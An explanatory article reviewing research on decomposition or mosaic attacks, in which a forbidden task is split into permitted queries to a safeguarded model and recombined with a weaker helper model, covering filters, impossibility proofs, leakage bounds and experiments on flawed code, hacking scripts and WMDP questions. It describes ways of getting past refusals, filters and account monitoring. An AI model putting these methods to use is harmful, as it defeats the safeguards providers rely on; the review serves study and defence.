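# How costly is it to reduce a forbidden task to permitted ones?

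## What it means to reduce a forbidden task to permitted ones

In the study of AI misuse, a reduction is a way of getting a forbidden task done by asking an AI service only permitted questions and combining the answers. The attacker, meaning whoever wants the task done, splits it into subtasks that each look harmless (decomposition), gives these to the service, and combines the replies outside the service's view (recombination). Researchers also use the terms decomposition attacks, mosaic prompts and capability laundering for much the same thing. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point to an earlier example in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots forbidden to harm humans together poison someone, each by carrying out an act that seems innocent.

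The attacker usually uses two AI models. The protected model is more capable and refuses the forbidden task; papers also call it the frontier, strong, victim or consultant model. The helper model is weaker and does not refuse, and the attacker runs it privately to split the task and combine the answers. A person can also do the helper's work.

### How a service withholds help

Services such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to reply to what a user types. The companies behind them use several layers of safeguards. One is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes training the model to refuse requests for disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity content, with extra practice against users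 who try to trick it.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI uses a monitor to check the text and pictures that users give its image generator, and to check the finished image before the user gets it. The company filters Astra's text in two stages. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology or cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model determines what kind of help the response would give and blocks the high-risk kinds. A flagged request is not always refused. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for one of its Claude models, the service passes life-science research questions and several kinds of security work to less capable models, and vetted professionals can apply for a version with looser safeguards.

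Account monitoring works more slowly. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human one, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. Under its guidance for GPT-5 developers, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

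Refusals and filters mostly judge one request at a time, together with whatever came before it in the same conversation. This is partly because the decision has to come before the reply, and partly because the service cannot always link related requests. OpenAI notes that some requests from developers' software carry no lasting conversation identifier, so a monitor that watches for misbehaviour by the model itself cannot join them into one history. The formal definition that Glukhov and colleagues give also treats each string of text separately. The provider fixes a set of permissible strings, and the mechanism passes those unchanged and replaces any other string with a permissible one, such as an apology.

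Safety evaluators also typically examine one interaction at a time, as Salem (2026) observes in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) say in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that standard monitors treat conversations in isolation. Such safeguards are stateless. Stateful safeguards also use earlier requests, and the large companies have some. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and the company reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it has widened the context its monitors use for high-risk users.

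### Where the word comes from

Computer scientists say that problem A reduces to problem B when a procedure that may call on a solver for B can solve A. Multiplication, for instance, reduces to squaring. Take a calculator whose multiplication key is broken but whose key for squares works. Its owner can still multiply any two numbers, because

ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2.

To find 7 × 5, the owner squares 12 (7 + 5), 7 and 5 to get 144, 49 and 25, subtracts 49 and 25 from 144 to get 70, and halves that to get 35. This takes three uses of the permitted key, none of which gives the product itself, plus an addition, two subtractions and a halving. A rule that forbade multiplying and allowed squaring would therefore require a few extra keystrokes from its target. Theorists would want to know exactly how many, since they count both the calls to the solver and the work between them.

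They also require the work between calls to the solver to be easier than the original problem. If the owner could multiply in their head, multiplication would "reduce" to squaring, weather forecasting, or any other task, because they could ignore the solver and write down the answer. The same issue arises with AI models.

The analogy is imperfect. Unlike the squaring key, a protected model may refuse a subtask or get it wrong. An attacker may also have to find a new way to split each task, whereas one formula works for every pair of numbers. Researchers who study AI reductions therefore tend to report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden tasks that an attack completes.

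### The homework helper

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chat tool that refuses to solve exercises the teacher has set but answers general questions about mathematics. One exercise is to find the largest rectangular pen a farmer can build with 40 metres of fence, using a long wall as the fourth side.

A pupil pastes in the exercise and the tool declines. The pupil then decomposes the exercise into two problems, writing the pen's area as a formula and finding where that formula is largest. In one chat, the pupil asks how to write the area of a rectangle when three of its sides add up to a fixed length L. The tool explains that if x is the length of each of the two equal sides, the area is x(L − 2x). In a fresh chat, the pupil asks where a curve of the form ax² + bx + c peaks when a is negative, and learns that the peak is at x = −b/(2a).

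The pupil combines the answers from the two chats on paper. With L = 40, the area is 40x − 2x², which peaks at x = 10, so the largest pen has an area of 200 square metres. The tool refused only once, and it never produced the number 200. A teacher who read only one of the chats would think the pupil was studying.

How much the tool helped depended on what this pupil could already do. Someone who did not recognise the exercise as a question about the peak of a curve would not have known what to ask. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about their mosaic prompts, where the user needs to know how the parts fit together and often does not, though in some cases the model may supply that structure too. A pupil fluent in algebra would not have needed the tool. The pupil who did use it had no answer key. They could try x = 9 and x = 11, find that both give 198, and feel fairly safe, but someone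 has to think of that check and do the extra work.

### Reductions are not jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets past a model's refusals so that the model itself produces the forbidden output. For example, a pupil jailbreaks the homework helper by posing as the teacher and getting the worked solution to the fence exercise. Multi-turn persuasion is a slower kind of jailbreak. The pupil might start with small talk about farming and coax the tool into solving the exercise over twenty messages, but the solution still appears in the chat. OpenAI tests Astra against attackers that probe and adapt over many turns, and scores each response by whether it could meaningfully help with something harmful, so a clean reduction could leave all the scores unchanged.

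For Salem, the difference is that no single response in a reduction is the harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a set of test tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The subtasks do not need to share a conversation or rely on earlier turns, whereas multi-turn persuasion does, because each message builds on the ones before it.

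Developers who learn of a jailbreak can train the model against it, because the model did something it should not have done. In a reduction, the model behaves as its makers intended, so they have no such misbehavior to correct. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) therefore argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the risk would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the system. They also concede that they did not try hard to jailbreak the models in their experiments, and that better jailbreaks might have beaten reductions on some of the tasks. An attacker will presumably use whichever method is easier.

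### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what they can use, and what counts as success. Jones and colleagues' threat model has four parts.

The attacker has a set of models. In each round, they review everything that has happened so far, choose a model, send it a prompt and receive an output. A test returns yes or no for any output; in the homework case, it would return yes for a complete and correct solution. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes, and fails if none passes within the limit on rounds. The attacker must also be unable to produce the desired output alone.

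If the set contains a single model, or copies of one, this is the ordinary question of whether someone can misuse that model. A user can do more with models that have different strengths because, as Jones and colleagues observe, many malicious tasks consist of parts that are hard but benign and parts that are malicious but easy. The protected model can do the hard parts, which give it no grounds for refusal, and the helper model will do the easy ones. Glukhov and colleagues had considered a user who draws every piece from one censored model, so every piece had to be permissible, whereas a helper can supply some pieces that are not.

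The question is meaningful only if the attacker would fail alone. Otherwise, an attacker who already has the forbidden text could ask a model to copy it out, the copy would pass the test, and every model that can repeat a sentence would count as dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues give a simpler example. A model that will print single letters of the alphabet can supply every letter of any forbidden document, but only a person who already knows the document can put them in order, and that person doesn't need the model.

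Jones and colleagues name two situations in which attackers are bounded. In the first, the misuse has to run automatically, so a human must fix the strategy in advance and cannot step in to fill gaps. In the second, the models exceed human ability and no human could do the task unaided. The paper's experiments mostly concern the first situation. Neither situation quite describes a person with a textbook, a search engine and patience, and it is less obvious what "alone" should mean for such a person.

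Later researchers have turned the condition into a rule for choosing test tasks. Brown and colleagues keep a question only if weak models get it wrong, safety-trained models refuse it, and strong models that don't refuse agree on the answer. Of the 4,042 machine-written questions on which the strong models agreed, the safety-trained models refused 1,227. The difficulty filter then left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. So weak models could already answer most of the refused questions, and refusing them withheld little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

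What is left after that subtraction is uplift: what access to the protected model adds to what the attacker could already do without it. Brown and colleagues define it for a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attack completes and r_weak the share that the helper model completes when asked directly. If a helper manages 10 tasks in 100 by itself and 35 with the protected model's answers, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The figure depends on the helper as much as on the protected model, and a stronger helper can shrink it by raising r_weak or enlarge it by making better use of the answers.

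### What an attacker has to spend

The only resource limit in the threat model of Jones and colleagues is on the number of rounds. Real attackers face other limits, and their reduction cost is the minimum queries, accounts, computing, time and skill they need to complete a forbidden task through permitted requests.

Splitting the task requires knowing how to divide it, or enough computing to have a helper model propose splits, many of which may be useless. Asking requires queries, the fees for them, and time to rephrase or replace subtasks that the service declines. It may also require more accounts, if the service notices a pattern and closes one, and a verified identity for the most sensitive capabilities. Recombining requires enough understanding to fit the answers together and to do whatever parts no service would do. It also requires a way to tell whether the result is right. The formal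 attacker already has a test and can apply it every round, but someone following a laboratory procedure may find out only by carrying it out, which takes materials and weeks of work.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how hard it is to reduce a forbidden task to permitted ones. On OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5%, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a real gain against people who ask for forbidden help in disguise, but an attacker using a reduction doesn't send such prompts. A test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which OpenAI reports in the same system card, is more suggestive. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The second figure matters more to an attacker who writes subtasks to resemble benign requests.

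Brown and colleagues tested models on their fifty biology questions, both by asking the questions directly and by having a helper model split them into subtasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the questions and 42% of the subtasks, while GPT-5 answered about 1% and 48%. More than half of the subtasks still went unanswered, so the safeguards did block some of them and must have hindered the attacker somewhat. But GPT-5 answered fewer of the whole questions and more of the subtasks. The differences are small and fifty questions are not many, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if a higher refusal rate meant that a reduction took more effort.

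## Why judging each answer on its own cannot rule a reduction out

Better filters might block some of the subtasks that models still answer, but Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no filter that judges one string of text at a time could block them all without making the model close to useless. Their arguments start from the provider's set of permissible strings, which they call P. They distinguish semantic censorship, which defines P by meaning, for example by excluding instructions for committing a crime, from syntactic censorship, which defines P by form, for example by excluding any text that contains a word from a list.

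### Predicting what a program will do

Models can write programs, and a provider may want to exclude any program that acts as a virus. Such a rule is semantic, because it depends on what the program does when it runs. Glukhov and colleagues appeal to Rice's theorem, published in 1953. By this theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

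Suppose a school wants to block every program that prints the number 200. A pupil submits a program that runs a long calculation and prints 200 if the calculation ends, and nothing otherwise. To sort all such programs correctly, the school's filter would have to determine whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real models. The theorem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas real models read and write strings of bounded length on computers with bounded memory. They rely instead on experience with antivirus software, whose makers still find it hard to establish what a program does when its writer is trying to hide it. In *Position*, the conference version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024)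 add that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably, and that insisting that every case be verifiable may be too conservative.

The theorem also rules out only filters that are never wrong. A provider could still block every virus by rejecting any program that its filter fails to verify as harmless, but many programmers would then have harmless code rejected.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption of unlimited memory by counting computing time. It uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker can quickly hide a forbidden request in such a puzzle. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and follows the request, while a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.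 The assumption about speed is reasonable, because providers want filters that use less computation than their models. But the attack is a jailbreak rather than a reduction, and the theorem establishes only that some models have this weakness. The authors accept that the model they construct may be contrived.

### Text that means something else to its reader

Glukhov and colleagues separately prove that, for text of bounded length, P must contain either every string or none if a provider judges outputs by meaning.

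The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the model can rewrite its answer using any invertible rule g that the user supplies, so a user who knows g can recover the original text. The second is that if an answer x is impermissible, then g(x) is also impermissible for anyone who can turn it back into x.

Now suppose that P contains some strings and excludes others. Take a permissible string, "The library closes at six", and an impermissible one, the worked solution to the fence exercise from the homework example. Let g swap these two strings and leave all others unchanged. A model might have found the solution, applied g and returned the sentence about the library. The provider sees only that sentence and does not know which rule the user has in mind, so it cannot rule this out. By the principle about meaning, the sentence is then impermissible, which contradicts its being in P. The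 same argument applies to every permissible string, so if even one string is impermissible, P must be empty.

The logic holds, but the swap is a poor attack because the pupil would have to write out the solution to specify it, and a pupil who can do that doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know the forbidden text in advance and would need a rule that works on any text, such as encryption. They also note that the models of 2023 made arithmetic mistakes and might not follow a complicated rule without a tool for running code. This limitation soon became less important. For the 2024 version of their paper, they got GPT-4-turbo to return unsafe answers in encrypted form, and other models did not recognise the answers as harmful.

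This proof is useful for studying reductions because it shows that the harm in a text depends on what its reader already has. The reader has a decoding rule in the proof, and has the answers to the other permitted tasks in a reduction.

### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov and colleagues describe a forbidden text w as a structure S applied to a set of permissible pieces:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

In the fence exercise, the pieces are the two formulas the pupil got from separate chats, and the structure is the instruction to put 40 metres into the first and find its peak with the second. Each piece belongs to P, so the filter returns it unchanged.

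This argument assumes much less than the other two. It doesn't depend on undecidable programs or secret codes, and it works against rules about form as well as rules about meaning. But the user must know S or be able to get it, and the filter must judge each piece without seeing the rest.

A provider might respond by shrinking P, so Glukhov and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the model may return only two strings, say "yes" and "no". The user asks it to work out the forbidden answer, convert it to binary, and reveal one digit at a time. The largest pen has an area of 200 square metres, which is 11001000 in binary, so a pupil could get the number with eight questions. The pupil learns something new this way, unlike someone who collects single letters to spell a text they already know.

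The method is slow for longer texts. A text of 1,000 characters, at the usual eight bits each, would take 8,000 questions. The method also fails against a provider that filters questions well, since every question must mention the forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this worst case relies on weak input filtering. Ordinary mosaic prompts rely on it less, because a question about the peak of a curve is as harmless as its answer.

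Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to get a guarantee. The provider writes a short list of approved inputs and a short list of approved outputs, with blanks for names and dates, and the model only picks from the lists, so the service becomes a large lookup table. The provider could then check every combination of entries for harm, although the researchers expect this to take an unreasonable amount of work. With 1,000 approved answers, there are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five of them. A provider that checked them all would no longer be judging each answer on its own, and its customers would have lost most of what they use a language model for. They recommend that providers treat the problem as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, and stop expecting a better classifier to solve it.

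### Measuring what an attacker learns

The definition of P sorts texts into two classes, so it cannot express how much closer an answer brings someone to a forbidden goal. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) replace this definition with a measure of what the attacker learns.

They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a text from a forbidden set, and scores 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Jailbreakers are security adversaries, and a model is secure against them if no input scores 1. An inferential adversary wants to learn something, and gains whatever the answers add to their knowledge. The pupil with the fence exercise was an inferential adversary, and would have scored 0 as a security adversary.

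To measure the gain, the authors compare how strongly the attacker believes the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange. They define impermissible information leakage as

leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)],

where p is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer. When several answers would count as forbidden knowledge, the leakage is the sum of this expression over all of them.

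Suppose the pupil thinks there is one chance in ten that the answer is 200 before the two chats, and nine in ten after them. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or 1.98. Comparing only whether the pupil's guesses are right or wrong would miss part of this change, because it ignores confidence. The logarithm alone would include the change in confidence, but it would give the same value for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since belief grows ninefold in both cases. Someone who gives the right answer less than one chance in a hundred cannot use it, so the measure multiplies the logarithm by the final belief.

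| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −0.16 |

The leakage is small for an attacker who was already nearly certain, so the measure behaves like uplift. The leakage is negative when the answers mislead the attacker. It also depends on who is asking, so a provider using the measure would have to guess what its attackers already believe.

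Adding up the scores of separate answers gives the wrong total. Suppose the pupil's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after one chat and from 0.3 to 0.9 after a second. The chats leak 0.33 and 0.99 when scored separately, a total of 1.32, but they leak 1.98 when scored together, because the early gain counts for more once the pupil is confident enough to act on it.

### How small leaks add up

How much an answer leaks depends partly on chance, so Glukhov and colleagues set their safety limit on average leakage. A mechanism that sits between the model and the user meets the limit ε if each question leaks at most ε, averaged over the answers the mechanism might return. The provider lists attackers with different starting beliefs, and the limit must hold for all of them. An individual answer may still leak far more than ε if such answers are rare.

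The authors then prove that k questions leak, on average, at most

kε + D,

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another once the fact that the attacker wants is fixed. D is zero if, for example, each answer is that fact plus some noise of its own. In that case the limits simply add up. With ε = 0.05, a mechanism that looks strict for one question allows 40 questions to leak up to 2. That is slightly more than the pupil's jump from 0.1 to 0.9, and about what someone gains by going from one chance in seven to certainty. To keep the total for 40 questions down to 0.05, the provider would have to hold each answer to 0.00125.

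When D is not zero, even a perfect limit on each answer can fail. For example, a school might have a hundred numbered rooms around a circular corridor and hold an exam in one of them, which pupils are not supposed to know. A pupil who doesn't know where the library is learns in one chat that the exam is seven doors clockwise from it, and in another that the library is room 12. Either reply alone would leave all hundred rooms equally likely, so each leaks nothing and ε could be zero. Together they reveal that the exam is in room 19, a leakage of ln 100, or about 4.6, all of which comes from D.

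The proof assumes that the k questions are fixed from the start. Real attackers can do better by adapting their questions to earlier answers. The automated attack in the paper's experiments also does this, using the answers to its first batch of questions to write the second.

The authors also give an example of a mechanism that meets the limit. They adapt randomised response, which survey researchers use to protect people who answer embarrassing questions. The mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. If the worst question would leak 0.5 without protection and the limit is 0.05, t has to be 0.1. Users then get a real answer one time in ten, and the service is on average a tenth as useful per question.

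However, an attacker who repeats one question in 40 fresh chats has a 98.5% chance of getting at least one real answer. This does not violate the bound, because the bound allows 40 questions to leak up to 2 in total and the real answer leaks at most 0.5. An honest user could also ask 40 times, and would often need to do so to get a real answer.

### What honest users lose

The randomised mechanism is crude, and a cleverer one might spare honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every mechanism of this type. What an honest user can learn from an answer is at most ε plus the sum of two quantities:

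- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's own question if someone already knew the answer to the forbidden one
- whatever the reply teaches an attacker about conclusions that are not forbidden

The provider must take the forbidden question and the attacker for which this sum is smallest.

Suppose a farmer actually has 40 metres of fence and a long wall. His question is the forbidden exercise itself, and anyone who knew its solution would have no uncertainty left about his pen. The first quantity is therefore zero, and he can learn no more than ε unless the reply also teaches permissible things. A visitor who asks when the library closes could not work out the answer from the area of the pen, so the limit leaves her plenty of room to learn. As the paper puts it, usefulness can be high only if the knowledge a person wants "is not itself specified by malicious knowledge".

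How much this matters depends on how many customers resemble the farmer, and the theorem gives no estimate of that number. If few honest questions came near forbidden ones, a provider could heavily protect those few topics and most people would never notice. Attackers who split tasks well are harder to stop this way, because they choose pieces that many honest people also request.

### What the theory owes to data privacy

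Glukhov and colleagues borrow much of this reasoning from research on data privacy, where people had already tried to protect secrets by checking one answer at a time. In the 1970s, designers of statistical databases let users ask for totals over groups of people but refused questions about groups that were too small. They also refused questions about groups that were too large, since a user could subtract such a group's total from the total for everybody and get the total for the few people left out.

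*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how to get round such a rule. Its example is a database of twelve university employees that answers only questions about groups of two to ten people. A user wants the salary of the one woman who is a professor of computer science. The database will not give it, but it will give the total salary of the men ($104,000), of the women ($90,000), and of the men together with this woman ($119,000). It will also give the total for the women together with this woman, which is again $90,000 because she is one of them. The user adds the last two totals, subtracts the first two, and gets her salary, $15,000.

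The group of men is an example of what Denning and colleagues call a general tracker. A user who has found one can work out the answer to any refused question by asking at most six permitted ones. Almost all databases have a general tracker, and finding one is usually easy. Tightening the rule on group size doesn't help much. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe restrictions would make the database useless for statistics and still leave the records exposed. *Secure Databases* (1979), published in the same journal issue as their paper, criticised protection mechanisms that keep no record of the information they have already given out.

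Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, found that adding small random errors to the answers is not enough to protect a database. An attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct nearly all of a database of n people unless the errors are on the order of √n, or about 100 for 10,000 people.

Separate publishers can also undo each other's precautions. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) called this a composition attack in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*. Suppose two hospitals in one city each publish anonymised records, grouped so that nobody can narrow a patient down to fewer than four records at one hospital or six at the other. An employer knows the age and postcode of an employee, Alice, and knows that she visited both hospitals. Four records in one table could be hers, and six in the other. Only one diagnosis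 appears in both groups, so the employer learns what she has, even though each hospital followed its own rule correctly.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork defined in *Differential Privacy* (2006), was designed with such problems in mind. It requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Several releases together still have a guarantee, but a weaker one, because their ε values add up. Forty releases with ε = 0.05 each have a joint guarantee of ε = 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4. An organisation can therefore set a limit on the total ε and stop answering when it is reached.

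The analogy with AI misuse fails in two ways. First, a hospital can publish an accurate average without exposing any patient, because an average over thousands of people hardly depends on any one of them. An AI service often can't separate what it wants to give from what it wants to withhold, since the farmer needs the same fact that the pupil must not have. Second, a provider can keep a budget only for users it can recognise. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this difficulty into a theorem about unlinkable accounts.

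### From possibility to cost

A provider that judges each answer alone cannot guarantee that nobody will assemble a forbidden result, unless it cuts the model down to something like a lookup table. The mosaic argument establishes this, and the exam-room example does the same for a limit on leakage. Neither shows how much work an attacker would have to do.

The tracker is an example of a reduction whose difficulty has been measured. Denning and colleagues give a formula that works on any refused question, and they count the queries it takes. The formula works because totals obey the rules of arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable formula for splitting tasks described in ordinary language. The mosaic argument establishes that permissible pieces exist, but not how much work it takes to find and combine them.

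The leakage theorems instead leave out the work of reasoning from the answers, because they treat the attacker as a perfect reasoner whose beliefs immediately reflect everything the answers imply. If a model reveals the product of two large prime numbers, in this idealised sense it has revealed the primes, because only one pair gives that product. Finding the pair could take longer than anyone has. The experiments in the same paper avoid this problem by measuring the beliefs of an actual helper model, but the results then depend on that helper. Even when the helper believes the right answer to a question, it still has more to do to complete a task.

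These theorems also do not show how often people attempt reductions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), a later formal treatment, includes experiments with language models but cautions that they do not establish how common such attacks are in practice. Glukhov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether the AI safety community wanted guarantees or would settle for evidence that safeguards work in tests. For a provider that settles for such evidence, the lack of a guarantee matters less than the number of hours and accounts an attack would take.

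The composition bound could in principle give a minimum for that number. If no answer leaks more than 0.05 on average and the answers do not depend on one another, an attacker who needs a total leakage of 2 must ask at least 40 questions. But Glukhov and colleagues do not estimate ε for any commercial service, and doing so would mean finding the worst case over all questions and all attackers. The calculation also requires that the answers not depend on one another. In the exam-room example, where they do, each answer leaks nothing by itself, yet the pupil needs only two questions.

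## Who splits the task and how much work it takes

The mosaic argument assumes that the attacker already has a suitable set of pieces, but someone has to find them. In manual splitting, a person sees a natural way to divide a kind of task and writes it down. In one-shot splitting, a helper model proposes a few related harmless tasks before it has seen any answers. In adaptive splitting, the helper asks some questions and uses the replies to decide what to ask next.

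### A person who sees the division

Jones and colleagues were the first to measure such reductions systematically, in the spring of 2024, using models that have since been superseded. Their largest experiment concerned programs with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might slip into a shared software project. It used 300 examples, made from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The protected model always did the ordinary programming, without being told of any flaw, and the helper made the malicious change. The protected models were three versions of Claude 3, and the helpers were five freely downloadable models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

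The person who devised this division had to notice that the hard part, writing a good program, is harmless and that the malicious part, adding a flaw to it, is easy. That one insight served for all 300 examples, so only the first required any thought about how to split the task. The attacker also has to know which flaw to introduce. The test set supplied the flaws, so the results don't include the work of choosing one.

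The table gives the percentage of the 300 examples on which each helper succeeded. In the middle column, the helper did both steps without a protected model.

| Helper | Alone, one prompt | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

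When used alone, Claude 3 Opus refused every time. Jones and colleagues emphasise its combination with Llama 2 70B, since neither model succeeded on more than about 3% of the tasks without the other. But an attacker would presumably choose Mistral 7B, which had the highest combined success rate and could already do a quarter of the tasks alone. Adding Claude 3 Opus only doubled Mistral 7B's success rate. With Mixtral, the gain was six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

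Splitting the task did not help much by itself. Mistral 7B and Mixtral did worse when they took both steps themselves than when they answered a single prompt, so their gains came from Claude's better programs. Llama 2 13B did poorly mostly because it refused about 84% of the final requests, even when it had a finished program to edit. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the single prompts but only 3% of the requests in the two-step version, and still succeeded on just 3.3%. Its main problem was lack of skill, which a protected model can supply.

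GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because paying experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers found it hard to judge the programs without a model's help, and an attacker with no more expertise would have the same trouble. Lenient judging by GPT-4 could have inflated all these rates. Leniency is unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%, but it might explain a rise from 25% to 31%.

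Jones and colleagues also tried manual splitting on explicit images of adults, with DALL-E 3 as the protected model and an older Stable Diffusion model as the helper. They labelled the shuffled pictures themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. On three sets of 100 captions, combining the models succeeded on 14%, 30% and 54%, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the best result without combining them. For the two sets with the higher rates, the researchers had worded the permitted request so that its result would be easier to edit. Someone who understands both steps can make such adjustments, which are part of the skill that manual splitting requires.

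### A helper that proposes related tasks once

Some tasks are hard for a person to split up. For these, Jones and colleagues had the helper write three harmless tasks that resembled the forbidden one. The protected model solved all three, and the helper then attempted the forbidden task using the solutions as worked examples.

The related tasks can resemble the forbidden task without being pieces of it. With the fence exercise, a helper might ask for the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 60 metres, then apply the same method to a pen with a wall on one side. The helper must recognise which harmless tasks share the difficulty of the forbidden one and carry a method from one problem to another. It doesn't need to work out how the parts of a solution fit together, because each worked example shows that. The human writes one set of instructions for all tasks of the same general type.

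In a test on 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded on 14 (10.8%) alone and 28 (21.5%) with help from Claude 3 Opus, the best result of any combination. Mistral 7B rose from 2.3% to 6.2% at best. The helpers almost never refused, so nearly all the failures must be due to lack of skill.

In another experiment, Mistral 7B wrote tweets meant to make a particular user think less of a politician. GPT-4 played the users, based on the tweet histories of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation. When the target was a single user, Mistral succeeded 47.3% of the time with one prompt, 68.0% when it wrote and solved related tasks first, and 71.7% when Claude 3 Opus solved those tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the related tasks, which requires no protected model. Claude accounted for a larger share of the gain when the same tweets had to work on two users at once (17.7%, 25.3%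 and 33.7%, in the same order). Since no real person read the tweets, the experiment is better evidence about the splitting method than about manipulation.

Success usually rose with the ability of both models. In the experiment on flawed programs, four of the five helpers did best with Opus, the strongest Claude. Jones and colleagues conclude that this kind of misuse will get worse as models improve. The pattern had exceptions. Mixtral, though larger than Mistral 7B, was much less successful at adding flaws to Claude's programs. Replacing the weakest Claude with the strongest raised Llama 2 70B's success rate only from 39.0% to 42.7%, which is within the margin of error.

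### A helper that asks in rounds

Jones and colleagues left adaptive splitting to later work. Glukhov and colleagues used it in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. They gave a helper a forbidden question and had it write up to three subquestions. The helper asked the protected model each one in a separate conversation and noted anything in the reply that was relevant to the forbidden question. It then read its notes, wrote up to three more subquestions, asked them the same way, and used all its notes to answer the original question. The protected model received at most six requests for each forbidden question. The human supplied a few worked examples of splitting and combining, the same ones for every question.

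This helper has to identify what information it still lacks and write subquestions that make sense to a reader who has never seen the original.

The forbidden questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computers. Glukhov and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two automatic filters flagged as unsafe: 126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity. They used three small open models as helpers and four protected models. Two were the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The other two had additional protection, one from stricter refusal training and one from unlearning, a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Filters also checked the questions and replies, and the helper received nothing if a filter flagged either one.

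The researchers compared splitting with PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it. Each method could make up to six requests. On average, splitting gave the helper more information about the correct answers, triggered fewer flags and took less time, partly because it often needed fewer than six requests. It also remained effective on the model that had undergone unlearning, even though unlearning had cut that model's score on the full WMDP test from 66% to 37.5%.

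An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, reports a smaller experiment with two helper models and only the biology and chemistry questions. With Mistral 7B as the helper, Glukhov and colleagues measured an average leakage on biology of 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for the jailbreak. On chemistry, the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter flagged about one request per three attempts at splitting, compared with roughly one per jailbreak attempt on biology and two on chemistry. Splitting with Llama 3.1 8B extracted less information (0.59 on biology and 0.38 on chemistry) but was flagged far less often, three times in a hundred attempts on biology, so an attacker worried about losing an account might prefer it.

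Three features of the experiment make these questions easier than a real forbidden task. First, many protected models would not have refused them. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the WMDP test, so an attacker could have asked Claude directly. Second, the helper only had to pick an answer, whereas an attacker usually has to carry something out. Third, the options in a multiple-choice question can suggest how to divide it, and an open-ended task has no such options. For example, a helper that has to say which of four towns is the highest can ask for the height of each. In the successful biology example that Glukhov and colleagues print, each of the three subquestions concerned one of the listed options, and the helper's confidence in the correct answer rose from 10% to 98.5%.

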